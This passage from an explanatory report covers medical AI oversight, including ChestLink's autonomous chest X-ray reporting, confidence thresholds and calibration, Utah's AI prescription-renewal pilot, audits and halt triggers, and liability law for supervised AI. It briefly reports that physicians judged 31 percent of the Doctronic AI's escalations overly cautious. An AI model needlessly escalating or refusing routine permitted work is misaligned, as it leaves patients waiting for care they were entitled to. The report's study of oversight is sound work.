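However, the software tests for only one disease. An eye specialist who examined the same patient might also notice glaucoma. A clinic that treats the AI test as a full eye examination loses that safeguard, which the pivotal trial did not measure.

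### ChestLink and the normal X-ray

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European approval in 2022 as a class IIb device. It looks for chest X-rays with no abnormality and issues the final report on them itself. Every other X-ray goes to a radiologist. According to Oxipit, the software first runs on a hospital's past X-rays, then works under supervision, and only then reports alone.

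In 2023, Louis Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. Specialists in chest imaging had judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal, including 617 critically abnormal.

| Result | ChestLink | Radiologists' original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for any abnormality | 99.1% | 72.3% |
| Sensitivity for critical abnormalities | 99.8% | 93.5% |

The comparison somewhat favours the software, because a radiologist may deliberately leave a minor or long-known abnormality out of a report. ChestLink also achieved its high sensitivity by being very cautious. It recognised only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays as normal, so it would have saved the radiologists little work.

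The software would have reported 130 X-rays on its own, including the 120 normal ones and ten abnormal ones, one of which was critical. To decide whether to remove the reviewer, a hospital needs to know how many of those ten a radiologist would have caught. If radiologists would have missed most of them too, automation would leave patients almost no worse off. Overall sensitivity is not enough to determine this, just as the tablet operator's average score was not.

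### Letting the model decide only the easy cases

ChestLink uses selective automation, in which a model decides only the cases where its confidence exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to a person. The threshold determines how much work the model saves and how many of its errors reach patients.

Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 2,000 are abnormal. An AI model estimates each X-ray's chance of being abnormal, and the hospital releases those with estimates below a chosen threshold without review. Radiologists read the others and miss 10 percent of the abnormal ones.

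| Release without review if the estimated chance is below | X-rays released | Abnormal X-rays among them | Abnormal X-rays missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 2 | 202 |
| 1% | 4,000 | 12 | 211 |
| 5% | 6,000 | 52 | 247 |
| 20% | 8,000 | 252 | 427 |

Each step saves 2,000 readings, but raising the threshold from 0.2 to 1 percent adds about nine missed abnormalities, while raising it from 5 to 20 percent adds 180.

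Selective automation can also be safer than reviewing everything. With a threshold of 1 percent, the radiologists read 6,000 X-rays instead of 10,000, and a third of those are abnormal instead of a fifth. If the extra time and the higher share of abnormal X-rays reduce the radiologists' miss rate from 10 to 9 percent, total misses fall to about 191, compared with 200 under full review. This benefit disappears if the hospital uses the saved time to cut staff.

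All of this depends on the model being well calibrated, meaning that its estimates match what happens. For example, one in 200 of the X-rays with an estimate of 0.5 percent should be abnormal. Suppose the hospital installs a new X-ray machine, and abnormalities among the released images become ten times as common as the model estimates. With a threshold of 1 percent, the hospital would release 120 abnormal X-rays instead of 12. The model might still rank the images in roughly the right order, so its AUC, which measures only ranking, would hardly change. The threshold would still be 1 percent and no radiologist would see the 120 images, so the hospital might not notice the problem.

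Good calibration on average isn't enough either. The 4,000 released X-rays might include 200 taken with a portable machine. If 4 percent of those are abnormal and only 0.1 percent of the others, the total is still about 12, as expected. But patients X-rayed with the portable machine face 40 times the risk. The hospital should check calibration separately for each machine and important group of patients, or have a radiologist keep reviewing X-rays from groups with too few cases to check.

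### Utah's prescription renewals

In a test, Utah is removing the reviewer in stages. In January 2026 the state agreed to suspend enforcement of certain laws so that the company Doctronic could use AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The AI may not issue new prescriptions or renew those for controlled substances. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

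Physicians review the renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy. For the next phase, Healthesystems reports that physicians will check every renewal for another 1,000 patients afterwards, whereas Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* mentions a 10 percent sample. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, so it has not yet tested renewals without prior physician review.

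The results for the first five months, summarised by Fierce Healthcare, are encouraging but limited. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. For the rest, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. Either the first or the second physician approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals. Physicians considered 31 percent of the AI's escalations overly cautious.

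The 97 percent figure is weaker than it looks. The second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so this check could raise the approval rate but never lower it. The physicians also work for Doctronic and judged the renewals on the information that the AI had gathered, so they may not have learned about symptoms it failed to ask about. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the state's medical licensing board, lists better record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

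The slides also report that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is a sensible benchmark for routine renewals, but agreement on common cases shows little about rare, dangerous ones. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that after three months the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits. An independent evaluation has begun.

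Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals, which would in effect move the threshold for escalation. About 9 percent of all requests were escalated needlessly and about 19 percent correctly. The company would need to show that tuning reduces needless escalations without letting the system approve many requests that should be escalated.

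The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused, but set up a joint working group with the board. In October, the state announced three more pilots, one of which lets Nolla Health's app prescribe acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians will review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then spot-check at least 10 percent each month.

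Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that, to advance, Nolla's AI must agree with the physicians in at least 95 percent of cases and miss no "hard stops", meaning patients who should not receive the drug. Setting the conditions in advance is good practice, but 100 patients are too few to test for missed hard stops. If five of them should trigger a hard stop and the AI catches all five, it could still miss up to 45 percent of such patients. Good evidence that the miss rate is below 1 percent would require about 300 hard stops, or 6,000 patients at the same rate. The weak test may be tolerable for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness and peeling, but it would be a poor model for blood thinners. Simulated patients could provide the missing hard stops cheaply.

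### Audits and the power to halt

When nobody reviews each case, an organisation needs another way to discover that the system has gone wrong. Experts usually check a random sample of the system's decisions. The sample must include cases that the model decided with high confidence, because nobody otherwise reviews them.

Suppose the hospital releases 4,000 X-rays a month and expects 12 of them to be abnormal. If experts reread a random 10 percent, they will find about one abnormal X-ray in a normal month. If the hospital halts automatic release whenever they find five or more in a month, chance alone would trigger a halt about once in 11 years. If the new machine raised the number of abnormal X-rays to 120 a month, the experts would expect to find 12, and the probability of a halt in the first month would be about 99 percent. If the number only doubled to 24, it would take ten months on average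 to trigger a halt.

An audit therefore protects later patients better than current ones. In the month of the fault, it finds about 12 of the 120 abnormal X-rays, and the hospital must reread the other 3,600 to find the rest. That delay is acceptable for a small shadow that a doctor can investigate a few weeks later, but not for a collapsed lung. Audits can replace case-by-case review only where staff can find and correct a wrong output before it does serious harm. They are also no use in a cockpit, where a mistake can be fatal within seconds. The Level 3 systems in EASA's latest draft guidance, whose human user may be remote or absent, would need automatic safeguards such as a runtime monitor.

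Someone must also be able to halt the system in practice. A hospital that gives up case-by-case review has to staff the two other layers of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe: systemic oversight, which uses many results to correct the system, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. The hospital should name the person who can halt the system and decide in advance what will trigger a halt, so that nobody has to argue for one while the software is saving money.

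An organization also needs staff who can take over the work if it switches the AI off. Halting automatic release would return 4,000 X-rays a month to the radiologists, or about 67 hours of reading at one minute each. In a prescription service, patients could run out of medicine unless doctors were available to take over. A hospital can rehearse the handover by switching the software off for a day every few months.

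## Who is liable when a supervised AI component contributes to harm?

The professional who accepted a wrong output, the hospital or company that employs them, and the maker of the component can all be liable for the same harm. The professional is often the easiest to sue, because a claim against the maker requires evidence about software that the injured person has never seen. A European directive covering products marketed from 9 December 2026 makes claims against makers easier, but does not change how courts judge the professional.

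### What a patient with a missed cancer must prove

Suppose a woman has a screening mammogram. The software marks it normal, the radiologist agrees after 16 seconds, and 14 months later a doctor finds a cancer that has spread. Whoever she sues, she must show that the cancer was already detectable on the scan, which is not true of every cancer that appears between screenings. She must also show that the delay made her worse off. If prompt treatment would have cured 60 percent of patients like her, an English court can find that it would probably have cured her. If it would have cured only 40 percent, she recovers nothing for the lost chance of a cure, however careless the reading was. Many American states do compensate patients for a lost chance.

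To win a negligence claim against the radiologist, she must show that his reading fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague. He may argue that competent radiologists rely on the software's "normal" tag when they have a long list to read. Her lawyers may answer that the software's instructions required a full reading of every scan. The maker can cite the same instructions to argue that it never meant the product to replace his judgement.

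The hospital is vicariously liable for its employees, meaning that it pays for their negligence even if it did nothing wrong. To hold it liable this way, the claimant still has to prove that the radiologist was negligent. Or she can argue that the hospital itself was negligent, perhaps because it gave him too many scans to read properly or never tested the software on its own scans. She would have to show that a reasonable hospital would have acted differently and that the cancer would then probably have been found. Records of his reading times might be her best evidence.

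In a product liability claim against the maker, a patient whose cancer was missed does not have to prove carelessness, but she must prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury. One missed cancer does not prove a defect, because software that finds 90 percent of cancers, as promised, still misses ten in every 100. If a fault cuts its sensitivity to 80 percent, it misses 20, but it would have missed ten of those without the fault, so the chance that the fault explains her case is only 50 percent. On statistics alone, the fault is the probable cause only if the software misses more than twice as many cancers as it should.

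She can avoid this problem if someone runs an earlier version of the software on her scan and that version flags the cancer. But the maker may be the only one who still has it. She must also show that a correct alert would have changed the radiologist's mind, and in the German PRAIM study radiologists rejected many of the software's alerts.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that English patients will usually sue the clinician and the clinician's employer, because that claim needs less evidence, especially about causation, and the employer can afford to pay. Software supplied without hardware also appears not to count as a product under England's 1987 product liability statute.

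### What the revised European directive changes

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It treats software, including AI that runs in the cloud, as a product no matter how the maker supplies it. Free software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

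A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, which can include mistakes users make when they aren't concentrating. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A maker whose safety argument depends on a person checking every output may therefore still be liable even if the instructions require those checks. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. Cancer-screening software arguably belongs in this category, though nobody can expect it to find every cancer.

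Under Article 13, the maker of defective software remains fully liable to the patient even if a third party's act or omission, such as the radiologist's mistake, contributed to the harm. The maker may be able to recover part of the cost from the hospital under national law. Without this rule, a maker could try to reduce its liability by arguing that the supervisor should have caught the error.

The maker of a component is liable too. If the mammogram software contains another company's defective image model, the patient can claim the full amount from either company, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. The product's maker can waive its right to a contribution by contract if the supplier of the software component is a small business.

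Makers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after sale. The Directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control. The maker has control for as long as it can supply updates, but it may have a defence if it supplied a safety update that the hospital never installed. A hospital that substantially changes a model without the maker's permission becomes liable as a manufacturer. If the maker tells hospitals to train the model on their own data, as Epic now does with its sepsis model, it has authorised the change and would probably remain liable.

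Access to evidence may help the patient most. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, in an easily understandable form where that is proportionate. She could ask which version read her scan and how well it performed on images from that type of machine. The court must presume a defect if the maker refuses to disclose, if the product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.

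The court must also presume that a proven defect caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect. If proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The Directive gives machine learning as an example of the complexity that could justify this. The maker can contest every presumption. If a patient's statistics put the chance at 50 percent, how much these rules help will depend on how national courts interpret "likely".

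An injured person has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Substantially modifying the product restarts that period. Manufacturers are not liable for defects that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed while the product was under their control, unless a country has removed this defence.

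### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Each EU country has to write the Directive into its own law. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), less than four months before the deadline, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve other countries had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October 2026. Ireland had still not published a draft when Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) appeared on 4 December, though its government said it would meet the deadline.

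National laws will differ even though the rules are meant to be uniform. Finland will not allow the defence for undiscoverable defects, and Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold for the presumptions in complex cases. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will be able to order suppliers and safety authorities to disclose evidence even if nobody has sued them. An independent expert can examine source code or training data before the other side sees it.

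Products already on the market stay under the old rules. If a hospital installed its software in 2025 and the maker never substantially modifies it, a patient whose cancer the software misses in 2029 cannot rely on the new presumptions.

The Directive also doesn't cover negligence by hospitals or professionals. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove that someone's fault had led to a harmful AI output. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for a new proposal. Lawmakers are divided over such rules. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc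 (2026) quotes a Green member who supports them and argues that harmful products shouldn't be excused as innovative, giving the example of a phone charger that explodes at home.

The withdrawal matters less for supervised components than this debate suggests. According to its preamble, the proposal did not need to cover cases where AI only gave advice and a person then made the decision, because a claimant could trace the harm to that person. This would have excluded most claims about cancers missed on scans that a radiologist had read. The preamble also assumed that a person who considers AI advice is as easy to hold responsible as one who works alone.

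The UK may follow the EU in treating software and AI systems as products. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed this on 8 October 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and that a final report should follow late that year. Until Parliament acts, patients in England will face the difficulties that Lawton and colleagues describe.

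### How American law differs

American patients also sue professionals and hospitals mainly for negligence, but federal pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, can block claims against a device's maker. In 2008 the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the safety of a device that went through premarket approval, unless the maker broke federal requirements. In 1996 the Court had allowed such claims over a 510(k) device because the FDA had only compared that device with an older one.

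Pre-emption protects few AI devices, because almost all of them take the 510(k) route. The law is less settled for devices that took the De Novo route. There is some logic to this, since makers get the most protection where the FDA has examined safety most thoroughly. But patients harmed by a premarket-approved device have little recourse if the FDA's reviewers missed something.

Other barriers to product liability claims affect more AI products. American courts have often treated software as a service or as information, which puts it outside product liability law. That is changing. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the maker of a chatbot app to proceed. In many states, a patient who claims that a design is defective must show that a safer design was feasible. For a neural network, this might require an expert to train another model and show that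 it would have found the cancer that the original missed.

The learned intermediary doctrine is another obstacle. It lets the maker of a medical product satisfy its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. This makes sense for a drug with a known side effect, because the doctor can choose another drug. A warning that software misses 10 percent of cancers is much less useful, because the radiologist still does not know which scans to read again.

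*Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) observes that uncertainty about who will be liable could discourage doctors from using AI. A brief in *JAMA Health Forum*, described by Medical Economics (2025), argues that AI meant to assist doctors could instead increase their legal risk and emotional strain.

### What mock jurors think of a radiologist who disagrees with AI

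To test that legal risk, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). Each read about a radiologist whose patient had sued him for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about AI. The table gives the approximate share of participants who thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care.

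| What the jurors were told | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, and half of its alerts are false | 49% | 73% |

Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found what he missed. Telling them how often the AI was wrong clearly softened that judgement in the brain bleed case. The differences in the lung cancer case were smaller and, with roughly 130 people per group, could easily be due to chance.

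These attitudes give radiologists a reason to accept alerts they believe are false, because a missed cancer can lead to a lawsuit and a needless recall rarely does. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists declined to recall about 400 of the women the software rated highest risk. If fear of a lawsuit had made them recall these women too, total recalls would have risen by about 36 percent.

Radiologists also have a weak legal incentive to catch abnormalities the AI misses, which is the main reason to have them supervise it. When the AI missed the abnormality too, jurors were no harsher than when the radiologist had worked without AI. A radiologist who passes everything the software marks normal would therefore face little extra legal risk.

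Courts would also need to explain error rates carefully. Software can perform poorly even if only 1 percent of its "clear" results are wrong. If six in 1,000 screened women have cancer, software that called every scan clear would be wrong only 0.6 percent of the time.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* reports a follow-up experiment with 282 people that tested whether the radiologist's behaviour also matters. Nearly 75 percent thought he had failed in his duty when he read the scan once, but only 53 percent thought so when he read it twice and reached the same wrong conclusion. A hospital might therefore adopt a second reading to protect itself in court. This would help patients if the radiologist formed a view before seeing the AI's result, but a rushed second reading might only make him appear careful in the records.

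Both experiments used short written cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The results are better evidence of which facts influence jurors than of how often radiologists would lose.

### The Tempe crash and Benavides v. Tesla

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel to intervene. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at her phone. It also found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path, partly because its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and had stopped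 putting a second employee in each car.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which settled with Herzberg's family, but they charged the driver with negligent homicide. *How to adopt AI responsibly in your clinical practice* (Brand, 2026) reports that the driver pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

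The second crash happened in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to stay attentive, when he dropped his phone. He drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour while bending down to look for it (Insurance Journal, 2026). His car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

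Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, monitored drivers poorly and oversold the system. In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

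Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and in July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) led a coalition urging the appeals court to overturn the verdict, arguing that it would create a duty to install features that are not standard in cars. The court listed the case as still pending, so the verdict is not yet a secure precedent. It does show that a jury can find a supervisor mostly responsible and still hold the maker liable for how it designed and sold the system.

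Under Article 13 of the new European Directive, by contrast, McGee's fault would not reduce what the maker of a defective car owed the two victims. They could claim full compensation from Tesla, which would bear the risk that McGee could not repay his share. The Directive does not provide for punitive damages.

### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest the accident is easier to identify than the many people who made decisions about design and staffing months earlier.

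The Tempe case fits this description only partly. The safety driver was not blamed merely for being nearby, because she neglected her job. But Uber had designed a job that people do poorly, watching a mostly reliable system for hours, and had weakened other protections. The criminal case dealt only with the driver's share of the fault. In the Tesla case, the jury heard about both the driver and the company and divided the fault between them.

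Lawton and colleagues apply a similar idea to medicine, warning that a clinician can become a "liability sink", legally responsible for AI recommendations that the clinician cannot fully understand and had little part in producing. Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors, has called for reform in the UK. It argues, as quoted by Marks & Clerk, that a patient may accuse doctors of negligence if they reject correct AI advice, and that doctors become the obvious target for a claim if they follow wrong advice.

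In Britain the clinician often does not pay personally, because the NHS employer is vicariously liable and a state scheme covers its claims. But the employer pays only after the clinician's fault is proved or conceded. Such a finding can harm a career, and clinicians involved in serious errors sometimes develop depression or post-traumatic stress. An American doctor's insurer must also report malpractice payments to a national database that hospitals consult when hiring.

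Lawton and colleagues suggest that software could predict the effects of each treatment instead of recommending one, so that the doctor and patient make a real decision. This gives the doctor a more meaningful role, but the predictions would be as hard to check as any other risk score.

### Should responsibility follow control?

One way to address the liability sink is to make each party liable for the risks it can control. Suppose software reads a million mammograms a year at 100 clinics and misses 600 cancers. If its maker could halve that number by spending £3 million on better training data, each extra cancer found would cost £10,000. No radiologist could achieve that reduction, but only the radiologist can notice that a particular image is blurred or that the patient has reported a lump. The maker should therefore be liable for the model's performance, the hospital for workload and training,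 and the radiologist for reading with care.

The main argument for keeping professionals answerable is that somebody has to feel responsible for the patient. A radiologist who could escape blame by saying the software had cleared the scan might stop looking carefully. Professional duties also give the patient a known person to question and a regulator to complain to. If makers faced greater liability, some might raise their prices or withdraw useful products.

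This argument supports punishing carelessness but not every missed error. The threat of a lawsuit can make a radiologist look longer, but it cannot make a cancer visible or give him more time for each scan. In the British eye-tracking study, readers using AI found only 39 percent of the cancers the AI missed. If that were the normal rate for competent readers, missing such a cancer would not by itself suggest negligence. Measuring how many planted errors a hospital's staff catch would help show whether a radiologist fell below the standard of care or the job was unrealistic.

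British law on self-driving cars comes close to assigning responsibility to whoever controls the car. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is still putting into effect, the person in the driving seat will be immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and an authorised company will be responsible for its driving. The person must still respond to prompts to take over. Under an earlier law, the insurer compensates victims first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured pedestrian would not have to prove a software defect.

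A similar scheme could work for medical AI. Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal by Helen Smith and Kit Fotheringham for clinicians and software companies to share the risk through a common insurance pool. If a million scans led to 50 valid claims averaging £200,000, the pool would need £10 per scan before administrative costs. Patients would be paid sooner, but careful and careless makers would pay the same amount under a flat fee. Contributions would have to be higher for products and hospitals with more avoidable errors, and measuring those errors requires monitoring that many hospitals lack.

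### Contracts, insurance and makers who accept liability

Contracts can override much of this division of responsibility. Suppose an English hospital pays a patient £500,000 and a court would assign 60 percent of the fault to the software company. The hospital could seek £300,000 from the company, but if their contract caps the company's liability at £50,000, the hospital bears £450,000. Lawton and colleagues warn that a company may exclude such contributions altogether. The European Directive forbids a maker to limit its liability to the injured person by contract, but largely leaves businesses free to divide the cost between themselves.

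Some makers of autonomous products accept liability because no professional reviews the output. The company behind LumineticsCore, the diabetic eye test, has said it takes responsibility for the software's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has argued that developers of autonomous AI should do the same. Doctronic obtained malpractice cover for its AI before it began renewing prescriptions in Utah. Mercedes-Benz said it would take responsibility for crashes caused by its Level 3 driving system while in control.

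Such promises are valuable because they give the maker a financial reason to reduce errors, and because an insurer has to estimate how often the product will fail. But their coverage is limited. A maker's promise to accept liability for wrong eye-test results does not cover missed glaucoma, which the test is not designed to detect, and a carmaker's promise may not apply if the driver ignores a request to take over.

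Ordinary insurance may not cover harm involving an AI component. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. A hospital that buys a summarising tool might later find that its general liability policy does not cover harm from a summary, though its malpractice policy might. Reed Smith advises companies to check their policies for exclusions and their contracts for who must cover whose losses. An insurer could also make human review a condition of cover, so a hospital that plans to stop case-by-case review should ask its insurer first.
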